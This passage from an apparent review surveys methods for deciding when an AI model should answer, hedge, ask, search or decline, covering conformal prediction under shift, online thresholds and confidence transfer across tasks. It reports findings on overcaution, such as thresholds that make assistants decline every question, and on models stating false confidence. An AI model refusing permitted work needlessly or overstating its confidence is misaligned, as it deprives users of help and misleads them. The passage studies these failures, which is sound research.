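The guarantee requires the relationship between prompts and right answers to stay the same and the weights to be accurate, as *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) emphasises. The first condition still holds when a quiz app sends more questions about mayors, but not when an election changes the right answers to those questions. Tibshirani and colleagues knew their weights exactly because they had created the shift themselves. The weights are much easier to find when only the shares of a few known groups have changed, since each weight is the new share divided by the old one. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves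 a guarantee for this case.

Reweighting can't help with a topic that is missing from the labelled sample, because there are no examples to reweight. A very rare topic causes a similar problem. Suppose only one of 1,000 labelled prompts is about tax law, but 15% of new prompts are. That labelled prompt gets a weight of 150, and so does a new tax question, which then holds 13% of the total weight of 1,150. The method treats the new question's unknown score as infinitely bad, and because more than 10% of the weight is on that score, the cut-off is infinite too. The method then has to accept every possible answer, which is valid but useless, so an assistant would do better to decline.

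### Two versions for language models

Outside tidy examples, a developer has no table of prompt types from which to calculate weights. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026), the weights come from a program that learns to tell old prompts from new ones:

1. Convert the labelled prompts and a batch of new, ungraded ones into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings near each other.
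2. Train a classifier to estimate the probability that a prompt came from the new batch.
3. Turn that probability into a weight for each labelled prompt. If the two batches are the same size, a labelled prompt with an 80% chance of being new gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4.
4. Find the weighted cut-off, but replace the new prompt's own weight with the largest weight in the labelled sample, so that one strange prompt can't make the cut-off infinite.

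Lin and colleagues divided multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large exam benchmark, into 17 subjects. For each of 16 open models, they set the cut-off on one subject and tested it on another, covering all 272 ordered pairs. They wanted the set of options to contain the right answer 90% of the time. For several models, the ordinary method missed this target on more than half of the pairs. Reweighting raised the median rate for every model. It helped most where the ordinary method had done worst and changed little where that method had already reached 90%. This suggests that reweighting responded to the change of subject and did not simply add options to every set, though the sets did become modestly larger.

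Lin and colleagues guarantee only 90% minus a gap that depends on how differently the model's scores behave on the old and new subjects. A developer can't measure that gap without grading answers in the new subject. The method also needs a batch of new prompts in advance, so it suits a hospital about to adopt an assistant better than it suits a single unexpected question. It produces a set of two or three exam options, not a decision to answer or decline. Lin and colleagues leave open-ended answers to future work.

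*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) handles mixtures of unknown proportions. A classifier estimates the probability that each new prompt belongs to each known group, and the method combines the groups' labels in those proportions. Suppose a prompt has an 80% chance of being mathematics and 20% of being an obscure fact. A cut-off that covers 95% of the mathematics scores and 70% of the obscure ones then covers 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70%, or 90%. This partly solves the problem of blurred groups, because the program no longer has to assign each prompt to a single group. But the proof requires the classifier's probabilities to be right on average in every mixture that might arise.

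They first tested the method on photographs from 26 groups, with a 90% target and 100 mixtures. For one of their image models, the standard deviation of coverage across mixtures was 2.6 percentage points without reweighting and 0.9 with it. When they averaged the classifier's estimates over a batch, the standard deviation fell to 0.6, the same as when they used the true proportions.

For language, Wang and colleagues had Llama 3 8B answer a mix of questions from TriviaQA and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The labelled sample had 1,638 questions, half from each dataset. For each new question, this version keeps the labelled questions with the most similar embeddings, gives the closest ones the most weight, and sets a threshold meant to catch a chosen share of the false answers. It doesn't use the group names. Over 100 mixtures, the ordinary and reweighted methods both caught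 roughly the intended share on average, but the reweighted results stayed closer to it from mixture to mixture. Wang and colleagues show this in a chart, without exact figures, and have no proof for this version.

The result is encouraging, but the test was easy because trivia questions look nothing like math word problems. The method also targets the share of false answers caught in each group, while most users care about the share of the answers they receive that are wrong. If an assistant caught 90% of the false answers in every group, seven of the 70 errors on obscure facts would remain. Even if it kept all 30 right answers, 19% of its answers about obscure facts would be wrong, compared with about 0.5% for everyday tasks.

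### Guarantees for overlapping groups

Many prompts belong to several groups at once, as when a nurse asks in Portuguese about a drug dose. Ten topics, ten languages and two types of user make 200 combinations. Certifying each combination would take 940 answers, or 188,000 in total. An older solution is to calculate a threshold for each group and apply the most cautious one among the groups a prompt belongs to. *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) describes this approach as computationally intensive and usually too conservative.

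*Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) builds the cut-off from one adjustment per group. Applied to a confidence threshold, this means an assistant might start at 0.70, add 0.10 for medicine and 0.05 for Portuguese, and require 0.85 for the nurse's question. The developer then needs 22 adjustments instead of 200 thresholds.

A program finds the adjustments with quantile regression, which fits a formula so that a chosen share of the data falls below it. Here, about 90% of the scores in every group should fall below the cut-off. The program also includes the new prompt in the fit. Because that prompt's true score is unknown, the program takes each possible answer in turn, refits the adjustments using that answer's score, and accepts the answer if its score is within the resulting cut-off.

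For every group, the probability that the set contains the right answer is at least 1 − α and at most

1 − α + (number of groups) / ((n + 1) × share of prompts in the group).

With 22 groups, 9,999 labels and a 90% target, the probability for a group that makes up 10% of prompts is between 90% and 92.2%. For a group that makes up 1%, the upper limit is above 100%, so the formula no longer rules out a cut-off that is far too cautious. A randomised version of the method gives exactly 90% for every group. In the team's simulations, quantile regression fitted without the new prompt could end up well below the target, even with samples many people would consider large.

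The same guarantee holds when the mix changes, as long as the new population differs only in how much weight each chosen group gets. The developer doesn't need to know in advance which change will occur.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), which proposes a rival method, concedes that the method above is inherently more powerful but reports that it produced much larger answer sets than necessary in practice. For an assistant, overly large sets would presumably mean declining more often. The paper also criticises the amount of computation needed to calculate a new cut-off for each test case.

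Treating every prompt as its own group would require an exact guarantee for each individual input, which is impossible without assumptions about the data. The third view faces the same limit. Most prompts don't appear word for word in the labelled sample, so the sample can't be used to estimate how often the model fails on each of them. Gibbs and colleagues treat the problem as a spectrum from one pooled group to every individual input, and a developer can choose any finite list of groups in between. Somebody still has to write that list, and a group that nobody thought of gets no guarantee of its own.

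### Updating the threshold after each answer

All of these methods rely on labels collected in the past. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, instead adjust the cut-off continually as results come in. Their method keeps a working error rate, αₜ, and uses it in place of the target α when calculating the cut-off for prompt t. After each result, it applies the rule

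αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a 10% target and the step size of 0.005 that they used, an error lowers the working rate by 0.0045 and a success raises it by 0.0005. One error therefore cancels out nine successes, and the working rate holds steady only if one result in ten is an error.

If the working rate starts at the target, the error rate over T prompts differs from 10% by at most 181/T. That allows a difference of 18 percentage points after 1,000 prompts but only 1.8 after 10,000. This bound holds for any data, even if the prompts change abruptly. If the working rate falls below zero, the method accepts every possible answer and can't make an error, so the rate has to rise again. If it goes above one, the method accepts no answer and always errs, so the rate has to fall. The rate can stay between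 these limits only if the long-run error rate equals the target.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of how much share prices would fluctuate. A fixed cut-off failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive one stayed close to 90%, deviating about as much as expected by chance. They featured four shares because the fixed method clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method also did well on the other eight they examined. A larger step size makes the cut-off react faster to a crisis but also swing between too strict and too lax.

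*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the stream of data. A program that accepted every possible answer nine times and none the tenth time would satisfy it. The guarantee also doesn't protect individual groups unless a developer runs a separate update for each one. With separate updates, guaranteeing an error rate within two points of the target for obscure facts would take about 9,000 graded prompts about such facts, or 90,000 prompts in total.

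For an assistant, a declined prompt would also count as a success and loosen the threshold, because it can't produce a wrong answer. The guarantee would then limit wrong answers per prompt received instead of per answer given, the same weakness as in Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' method.

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) describes a way to update an assistant's threshold that limits errors among the answers it gives, using only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from the user. The program keeps weights on 1,000 possible thresholds and draws one at random for each prompt, with higher odds for those that have done well. With a 10% error target, the penalty is zero for a right answer, about 0.1 for declining and about 1 for a wrong answer. If the assistant shows an answer with a score of 0.8 and the user marks it wrong, the program can penalise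 every threshold up to 0.8, since each would have allowed the same answer. This makes learning much faster than updating one threshold at a time.

In a simulated conversation, one model asked questions about a series of texts, GPT-5.4 answered them, and another model graded the answers. After 15,000 questions, about 11% of the answers given were wrong, close to the 10% target, compared with about 19% when the assistant never declined. The formal guarantee is looser, allowing about seven more wrong answers per 100 prompts than the target after 30,000 prompts, with 90% confidence. The method also applies only one threshold at a time to all prompts. On mixtures of two question sets with a 10% target, 16% to 21% of its answers to Natural Questions were wrong, compared with 5% to 7% on TriviaQA, so updating the threshold does not remove the need for separate groups.

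In these experiments, the feedback came from models that had the correct answers, which real users often lack. Someone who asks who was deputy mayor in 1911 may believe a plausible but invented name, and a patient may learn that a dose was wrong only weeks later, if at all. If users notice half of the errors, an assistant that keeps reported errors at 10% is wrong 20% of the time. A developer could instead pay experts to grade a random sample of answers each week. Their grades would be more reliable, but the threshold could adapt only as fast as they work.

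## Fifth view: hedge, ask or look it up before declining

Supporters of the fifth view think an assistant should decline only when nothing else it could do is likely to help. Even a carefully set threshold only lets the assistant show its answer or withhold it. In conversation, they argue, it can also say how sure it is, give only the part it is sure of, ask what the user meant, search the web, or pass the question to a stronger model or a person.

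### The case against silence

Much of what people ask for, such as a cover letter, has no single right answer, and even a mediocre draft gives the user something to edit.

A doubtful answer can also be useful if the user can check it. A programmer who can test a suggested fix in a minute loses little more from a bad suggestion than from none. If an error is only 1.1 times as bad as declining, then under Chow's rule the assistant should offer any fix with more than about a 9% chance of working.

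Critics of OpenAI's 2025 proposal to stop penalising abstention also make a commercial argument, predicting that frequent "I don't know" replies would drive users away. This is plausible, though confident errors could drive them away too. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites an investigation in which ChatGPT answered incorrectly 67% of the time, used phrases such as "it's possible" in only 7.5% of responses, and never declined. The fifth view does not defend such errors, since an assistant that followed it would have hedged or checked far more often.

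### One legal question, nine responses

Suppose a tenant asks how long a landlord has to return a deposit. The deadline depends on the state, which the tenant hasn't mentioned. The rest of the conversation makes one state 60% likely, and the model has a 90% chance of remembering any given state's deadline correctly. If it answers for the most likely state, it has a 54% chance of being right, ignoring states that share a deadline.

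A wrong deadline counts as a loss of 10 units for the tenant, who may then wait too long to make a claim. Getting no answer counts as a loss of 3 units, for the trouble of finding out elsewhere. The threshold for answering is therefore 70%, and an assistant that can only answer or decline should decline. The table adds the other options, with invented figures for the effort each one takes. A search is assumed to raise the chance of having the right deadline for a given state to 98%, and a stronger model to raise it to 97%.

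| Response | Effort or delay | Chance that the tenant acts on an error | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer plainly for the likeliest state | 0 | 46% | 4.6 |
| Give the same answer with a warning | 0.7 | 23% | 3.0 |
| Explain only that state law sets the deadline, and where to find it | 1.5 | 2% | 1.7 |
| Ask which state, then answer from memory | 0.5 | 10% | 1.5 |
| Search for the likeliest state's deadline | 0.2 | 41% | 4.3 |
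| Ask which state, then search | 0.7 | 2% | 0.9 |
| Pass the question to a stronger model | 0.1 | 42% | 4.3 |
| Send the tenant to a housing adviser | 2.5 | 2% | 2.7 |
| Decline | 3.0 | 0% | 3.0 |

The warning row assumes the tenant catches half of the errors and then looks elsewhere. If they catch fewer, the warning is worse than declining.

The best option here is to ask where the tenant lives and then search. Searching alone hardly helps, because the assistant can't find that location online. For the question about the deputy mayor in 1911, searching is more useful than asking, since the user can't supply the missing fact but an archive might have it. An assistant therefore needs to know why an answer is doubtful as well as how doubtful it is.

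The same figures give the value of a clarifying question. Without one, the best response has an expected loss of 1.7. If the assistant already knew the state, searching would have an expected loss of 0.4, so learning the state reduces the loss by 1.3, more than the 0.5 that asking adds. Economists call this reduction the value of information, and *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies it to assistants that must choose whether to ask. But if the user only wanted the deadline for a short story, and an error counted as 1 unit of loss instead of 10, the expected loss would be 0.46 for answering plainly and 0.6 for asking, so the assistant should simply answer.

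### Answering with stated uncertainty

A warning is useful only if it makes people reject a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. If the tenant ignored 30% of hedged answers, whether right or wrong, the expected cost would be 0.7 × 4.6 + 0.3 × 3, or about 4.1. This is a weighted average of the costs of answering plainly and declining, so it can't be lower than both.

User studies have had mixed results on whether hedges pass this test. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, describe an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. But *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier work in which hedging made people less confident and less willing to accept answers, but no more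 accurate.

Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detailed warnings work better. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with prepared answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or red shading on words the model had given low probability. People could search the web or follow links before answering.

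The shading made people agree with the AI more often. The other two displays didn't, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw the step-by-step diagram also checked less themselves, perhaps because the checking seemed to be already done. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

This result is discouraging for hedging, but the study didn't test hedging at its best. The team deliberately used ordinary uncertainty scores without selecting for quality, and such scores often indicate too much confidence in wrong answers. The questions were also so hard that people may have been unable to act on a good warning, whereas a programmer who can run the code is much better able to do so.

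If an assistant gives only the reliable part of an answer, users don't have to interpret a probability. The conformal methods that remove doubtful claims from biographies do this with a statistical guarantee, but they sometimes leave very little text.

### Asking a clarifying question

Asking a clarifying question can improve an answer when the user has the missing information. *If Only My CGM Could Speak* (2026) tests this with an assistant that answers questions about readings from glucose monitors, which people with diabetes wear. The assistant received 63 ambiguous questions from real users for each of four people's data. One round of clarification raised the accuracy of its reported values by an average of 4.3 percentage points. F1, which combines precision and recall, rose by an average of 5.5 points but did not improve for one of the four people. The gains are modest, and the user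 was simulated by a program with access to the underlying data templates. Real people might give less helpful replies.

The assistant also has to ask the right question. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants a figure from a company's tax table, which covers both 2018 and 2019. One system asked for "more context", the user repeated the request, and the system gave the wrong figure, 131,028. Another asked which period the user meant, learned that it was the end of 2019, and correctly answered 73,260. A good question only removes the ambiguity, and *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that answering correctly afterwards is still the bottleneck.

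A less obvious drawback of asking is that people who have answered a question may trust the reply too much. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or buying a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant asked two clarifying questions before each recommendation. Everyone received three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the instructions. In the smart-lock task, for example, the instructions required installation within a week, and the assistant could ask whether the user wanted to install the lock personally. A recommendation could follow that preference and still miss the deadline.

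People who had answered the assistant's questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. But they spent less time reviewing the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were also more likely to accept an error if it concerned something the assistant had asked about. Their general trust in the assistant did not differ from the other group's, so a survey about trust would not have shown the effect.

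Zheng and colleagues planted the same number of errors with and without questions, so they measured how people treat errors, not whether questions prevent them. In the tenant example, asking reduces the chance of a wrong answer from 46% to 10%. A tenant who answered a question and caught none of the remaining errors would still act on fewer errors than a tenant who received a warning and caught half. The effect Zheng and colleagues measured matters more when a question removes only a little doubt.

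### Looking it up

Search is very effective on short factual questions. GPT-5 got only about half of SimpleQA right in Kalai and colleagues' tests, but *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 95.1% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning and web search. About 3% of SimpleQA's questions are thought to contain errors, so there is little room for improvement.

Fan and colleagues therefore built a harder test from 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and code. A language model playing the user asked two follow-up questions in each conversation, and the assistant had to cite sources for its factual claims. Another program opened the sources and checked whether they supported the claims. The table gives the percentage of claims that failed this check or, for coding, the percentage of responses that used a package or function that doesn't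 exist, or made a similar mistake.

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| with search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved Claude's average failure rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter, but it made Claude slightly worse at coding and GPT-5.2 slightly worse on legal cases.

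The questions are deliberately difficult, and a true claim fails if the cited source doesn't support it, so a 30% failure rate doesn't mean that 30% of what Claude tells an ordinary user is false. The checking program also disagreed with human annotators about one time in eight on whether a source supported a claim. More capable models failed less often within each company's range, so newer models probably do better.

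The failures that remain are hard for users to notice. On research questions, search reduced the share of Claude's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%. But the source still didn't support the content in 29.5% of Claude's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's. One reason is that the models couldn't open PDFs from the search results, and many papers are available mainly in that format. A user who sees a link to a real paper may assume someone has checked the claim. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises experiments in which access to sources sometimes helped people spot wrong answers, but citations also raised trust when the support was weak.

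Searching can fail at several other points. *SEALQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects questions for which the web returns conflicting or unhelpful results, and models such as GPT-4.1 got almost none of the hardest set right. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, put the right page at the top of the first search results for two open-weight models, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron. The models opened a page with the decisive evidence in fewer than half of the attempts.

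Putting the decisive passage directly into the conversation, instead of an irrelevant one, raised accuracy by 51 percentage points for Qwen3.5 and 22 points for Nemotron. Nemotron gained less partly because it kept searching. In 19 of 51 attempts, it used up its 20 rounds and returned nothing, although it had the evidence from the start. These tests used only 25 or 26 questions per model, so the exact figures are uncertain.

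A model can also repeat its wrong first answer after a search has found the right one. In a larger experiment, Pagadala and colleagues gave four models passages containing the right answer, along with a wrong answer that the same model had given earlier. Nemotron repeated the wrong answer in 27.5% of responses when it was worded confidently ("The answer is...") and in 7.5% when it was hedged ("My best guess is..., but I'm not sure"). The other three models repeated the confident version at most 3% of the time. For a model like Nemotron, hedging therefore has a benefit that studies of users can't measure, and searching before the first answer is safer than searching after it.

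### Passing the question on

A stronger model can answer some questions that a weaker one would have to decline, but it may still be unreliable, so it needs a confidence threshold too. In the example of 1,000 prompts, the assistant gets 30 of the 100 obscure facts right. If it passed all 100 to a model that got 60 right, it would make 30 fewer errors without declining any. But if each error subtracts three points and each right answer adds one, the stronger model's answers would score −60, whereas declining all 100 would score zero.

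Handing doubtful cases to a person works badly if the person sees the AI's doubtful answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examines 122 items on which an AI model had low confidence. The model got 76 of them wrong. Seeing the model's two most likely answers made people considerably more accurate on the items it had got right, but did not meaningfully help them on the items it had got wrong. On the latter, people adopted a wrong AI answer more often than not. This problem did not appear when people answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers. A hospital that sends uncertain questions to a pharmacist should therefore probably leave out the model's answers, even though this gives the pharmacist more work.

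### Knowing when to use the alternatives

All of these alternatives have drawbacks, so an assistant still has to estimate when its first answer is unreliable. Attaching the same warning to every answer can't replace that estimate, because it doesn't help users decide which answers to check. The major chatbots already carry a warning that they can make mistakes, and Villavicencio and colleagues note that people often accept wrong answers anyway.

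Deciding when to ask a clarifying question involves the same trade-off as setting a threshold. *CLARA* (2026) compares two systems that decide whether to ask researchers what they mean by a query about cancer genomics data. One asked whenever the ambiguity would have seriously changed the result, but it also interrupted researchers needlessly on 13 queries. The other was much more accurate overall and interrupted far less often, but it failed to ask about one query whose result depended on the interpretation. Which system is better depends on how harmful a misleading result is compared with a needless interruption.

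Whether a model would decline to answer may not be a good guide to when it should search. Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about real but obscure artworks and research papers, and about invented ones. The models were more likely to decline on the invented items and to guess on the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure items leave a few traces in the training data, enough to make a guess worthwhile. An assistant that searched only when it would otherwise have declined would often search for things that don't exist and skip obscure facts that a search could find. Extended reasoning may help, since it made GPT-5.2 decline considerably more often on the obscure items, but the DeepSeek models showed the opposite trend.

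## Does a confidence score mean the same thing on every task?

An assistant needs an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, whether it responds to doubt by declining, searching or asking. A single threshold can work for every task only if the estimate means the same thing on each. For example, answers scored 0.8 would have to be right about as often when they name a deputy mayor as when they fix a script.

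A confidence score may not mean the same thing on every task. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained a question-answering model on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on mixtures of SQuAD and five other question sets. The model was overconfident on the unfamiliar questions. When it used a threshold on its own probabilities to decide when to answer, it could answer only 48% of the questions while keeping accuracy at 80%. The researchers then trained a second model to predict the first one's errors, using some questions from outside SQuAD, and the answer rate rose modestly to 56%. The extra questions helped even though they came from a different set than the unfamiliar test questions.

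### Three ways a score can fail to transfer

Suppose a model answers 100 questions on one task and gets 80 right. It gives 80 of its answers a score of 0.9, and 72 of those are right. It gives the other 20 a score of 0.4, and 8 of those are right. The scores are perfectly calibrated, and a threshold of 0.85 lets through 80 answers, 10% of them wrong. The developer then applies the same threshold to 100 questions of another kind, where any of three things can go wrong:

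- **The scale shifts.** The model sorts its answers into the same two groups, with the same number right in each, but the scores are now 0.97 and 0.88. All 100 answers pass the threshold, and 20% are wrong.
- **Ranking ability falls.** The model again gets 80 right and gives 80 answers a score of 0.9, but now 80% are right in both groups. The threshold lets through 80 answers, 20% of them wrong.
- **The base error rate changes.** The model gets only 40 right but separates right from wrong as well as before, giving the high score to 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. The threshold lets through 36 right answers and 24 wrong ones, so 40% are wrong.

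To recalibrate, the developer grades a sample of answers from the new task and replaces each score with the share of correct answers among the sampled answers with that score.

| Change on the new task | Answers shown | Share wrong | Shown after recalibration | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale shifts | 100 | 20% | 80 | 10% |
| Ranking ability falls | 80 | 20% | 0 | – |
| Base error rate changes | 60 | 40% | 0 | – |

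Recalibration fully repairs the shifted scale by turning 0.97 and 0.88 back into 0.9 and 0.4. When ranking ability has fallen, it turns both scores into 0.8, and when the base error rate has changed, it turns them into 0.6 and 0.1. In both of these cases, no score reaches the 0.85 threshold, so the assistant declines every question. This is better than showing users a set of answers of which 40% are wrong, but it makes the assistant useless for that task. Lowering the threshold doesn't help much, because the lowest achievable error rate is 20% in the first case and 40% in the second. To answer some questions at 10% risk, the assistant would need a score that ranks answers better or a more accurate model.

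The example also shows why studies of transfer can seem to contradict each other. The AUROC is 0.75 on the original task and stays the same when the base error rate changes. A researcher who measured only ranking ability would report that the score had transferred perfectly, even though users saw four times as many errors per answer.

### Confidence that barely falls as errors rise

In practice, confidence scores often change little with the difficulty of the task. In Kotte's tests of open-weight models, average confidence stayed between 74% and 97%, while the error rate ranged from 3% for extracting data into JSON to 80% for NQ Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google. Accuracy on NQ Open was therefore only 20%, more than 50 percentage points below even the lowest average confidence. Calibration error ranged from 0.05 to 0.61 and tended to be highest where the models made the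 most errors. The confidence scale was badly distorted, but these averages can't show whether the scores still ranked right answers above wrong ones.

A much newer model had a similar problem on a legal task. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) uses passages from American court opinions that cite an earlier case. The model has to pick, from five options, the ruling for which the court cited that case. Demir replaced the correct option in 31% of the items and added a sixth option, "none of these". In a 1,000-item pilot, GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, still picked a ruling in 60% of the items where none was correct, and its stated confidence in those picks averaged 0.91.

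The score was still somewhat useful. When Demir had the system decline whenever its stated confidence was below 0.90, it made about as few wrong picks as when a second model, designed to output probabilities, checked each answer. But a user who took the scores literally and set the threshold at 0.80 would have had little protection against wrong picks, and Demir notes that finding the right threshold requires labelled data.

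The direction of the distortion can also vary from task to task. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on predicting yes-or-no outcomes from rows of data in 31 datasets, on subjects including medicine, finance and transport. On many datasets, a model's probabilities for the outcome were consistently too high or consistently too low, and no single correction can fix both problems.

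Ren and colleagues also measured how well the models' confidence separated right predictions from wrong ones. The AUROC ranged from around 0.4, which is worse than chance, to nearly 0.9, and was highest on tasks the model already did well. This limits selective prediction, which is most valuable on tasks where a model makes many errors. However, the outcomes in these datasets are partly luck, since two people with identical records can fare differently, so confidence could be a better guide when the question has a fixed answer. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

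Their results also suggest a problem with the fourth view, that thresholds should be set by group. When GPT-4o-mini predicted other columns of the same tables, only 19% of the variation in its performance was between datasets. The rest was between columns of the same dataset, so good results on one medical question were weak evidence of good results on the next. The between-dataset share rose to 53% after an adjustment for how predictable each column was, which suggests that models do have strong and weak subjects. But users see the unadjusted errors, so a developer has to set the threshold for those, and a group such as "medicine" may be too broad for that.

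### Moving a threshold to another task

A change of language is about the mildest shift an assistant will encounter, because the questions can stay the same. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) compares 25 models on the same questions in English and other languages. Outside English, accuracy fell by an average of 3.5 percentage points, but confidence fell by only 1.8. For each model, the study set the lowest confidence threshold that gave 95% accuracy in English, which let through 85% of answers on average. Keeping 95% accuracy in the other languages required new thresholds, which let through 73% of answers overall and 60% in Tamil. Correcting for a shift of less than two points in confidence relative to accuracy therefore reduced the number of answers by about a seventh.

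Larger shifts can make a threshold worse than having none. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested twelve versions of four open models with three to eight billion parameters. Moon recalibrated their P(True) scores on graded TriviaQA answers, then applied a threshold of 0.75 to choose which answers to show on PopQA, where many questions are about little-known people and works. Moon scored the results with the open rubric and a reward of 0.75 for declining.

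The threshold let through 29% of the PopQA answers and scored lower than declining every question would have. It also scored 0.071 lower than a much cruder method, a line in the prompt telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". Over the two question sets combined, the crude method scored about the same as declining everything. If that was also true on PopQA alone, only about half of the answers that passed the threshold were right, although each was supposed to have a more than 75% chance of being right. With graded answers from both question sets, the same threshold let through 17% of answers, and 82% of them were right.

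In the other direction, from PopQA to TriviaQA, the threshold was too cautious but did less damage. It beat the "I abstain" line by 0.104 at a threshold of 0.5, with no clear difference at 0.75. Using labels from an easy task on a hard one therefore seems riskier than the reverse. If most high-scoring answers were right on the easy task, recalibration gives a high score a high probability of being correct, and that probability is too high for the hard task.

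A threshold set on one task can also make an assistant decline too often on another. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) sets a threshold on MMLU, a large exam benchmark, and applies it to ARC, another set of multiple-choice questions. The answer rate was 28.8%, compared with 69.5% for a threshold set on ARC itself, and it was zero for the Qwen and Gemma models. The paper also reports that no threshold carried over from Natural Questions to TriviaQA, and concludes that such question sets are incompatible. That conclusion is doubtful, because the assistant answered nothing even when the threshold came from TriviaQA's own labels. A high error rate or too few labels would explain this just as well as a failure to transfer.

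### Training on one subject, testing on another

The best evidence for transfer comes from models trained to report confidence in one subject and then tested on another. Wu and colleagues tested the small model they had trained on mathematics on SimpleQA's obscure factual questions, without further training. They also tested a score from the critic, a separate network that predicts rewards during ordinary training for accuracy. The table shows a smoothed version of calibration error on 100 very hard mathematics problems and on SimpleQA.

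| Model and score | Maths: right | AUROC | Calibration error | Facts: right | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 29.1% | 0.715 | 0.632 | 6.2% | 0.561 | 0.821 |
| Trained to report confidence | 39.5% | 0.902 | 0.177 | 5.8% | 0.704 | 0.459 |
| Trained for accuracy, critic's score | 38.7% | 0.881 | 0.061 | 3.1% | 0.734 | 0.665 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 0.699 | 0.431 | 54.5% | 0.556 | 0.451 |
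| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.706 | 0.160 | 43.8% | 0.838 | 0.098 |

Training on mathematics clearly improved both the ranking and the scale of the model's confidence on factual questions. Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a transferable skill that doesn't depend on knowing the facts. But the resulting scale is still unusable. The model is right 5.8% of the time, and its calibration error of 0.459 implies an average confidence of around 50%. With a threshold of 50%, it chose correctly between answering and declining on 54% of the questions, up from 14% before training, whereas declining every question would have been correct 94% of the time.

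The critic's score had the lowest calibration error of any score on mathematics but was poorly calibrated on facts, although it ranked factual answers slightly better than the stated confidence did. A developer who chose between these two scores by their calibration on mathematics would have picked the one that was less well calibrated on facts.

The two commercial models, which Wu and colleagues did not train this way, differ from each other. Gemini 2.5 Pro had nearly the same accuracy and calibration error on both tests, but its ability to rank answers by confidence failed, with AUROC falling from 0.70 to 0.56. GPT-5's confidence was better on facts than on mathematics by both measures. Its calibration errors, 0.16 on mathematics and 0.10 on facts, suggest that one model can keep a roughly consistent scale across two very different tasks, though the mathematics test is small.

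Other methods also keep some of their benefit on new subjects. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models on mathematics to report confidence before and after they reason. At both model sizes tested, 7 and 30 billion parameters, it had the lowest calibration error of the methods compared on TriviaQA and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) finds that its method still outperforms others when the model moves between mathematics and code. But a method can outperform others on a new subject and still be badly calibrated there, and *CALIBER* describes calibration outside the training subject as a remaining challenge.

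Probes, the small classifiers that read a model's internal state, seem to transfer less well between tasks. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that they work reasonably well on new datasets within a subject, especially mathematics, but not consistently across subjects. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar negative result for related signals moved between factual recall, logic and mathematics. This somewhat weakens the case for the second view, because probes need the least compute of the good scores it could use. A general assistant might need a probe trained on many kinds of task, or a separate probe for each.

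### Self-assessment by kind of task

A model can also judge its chances before it attempts an answer. Yang and colleagues gave 722 Python programming problems to models that had learned from mathematics or science alone whether to attempt a problem or hand it over. They measured the decisions by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the two choices, so a model that always makes the same choice scores low. Before training, both models attempted every problem. The training that transferred best raised macro-F1 from 0.36 to 0.64 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 0.41 to 0.63 for the four-billion-parameter one.

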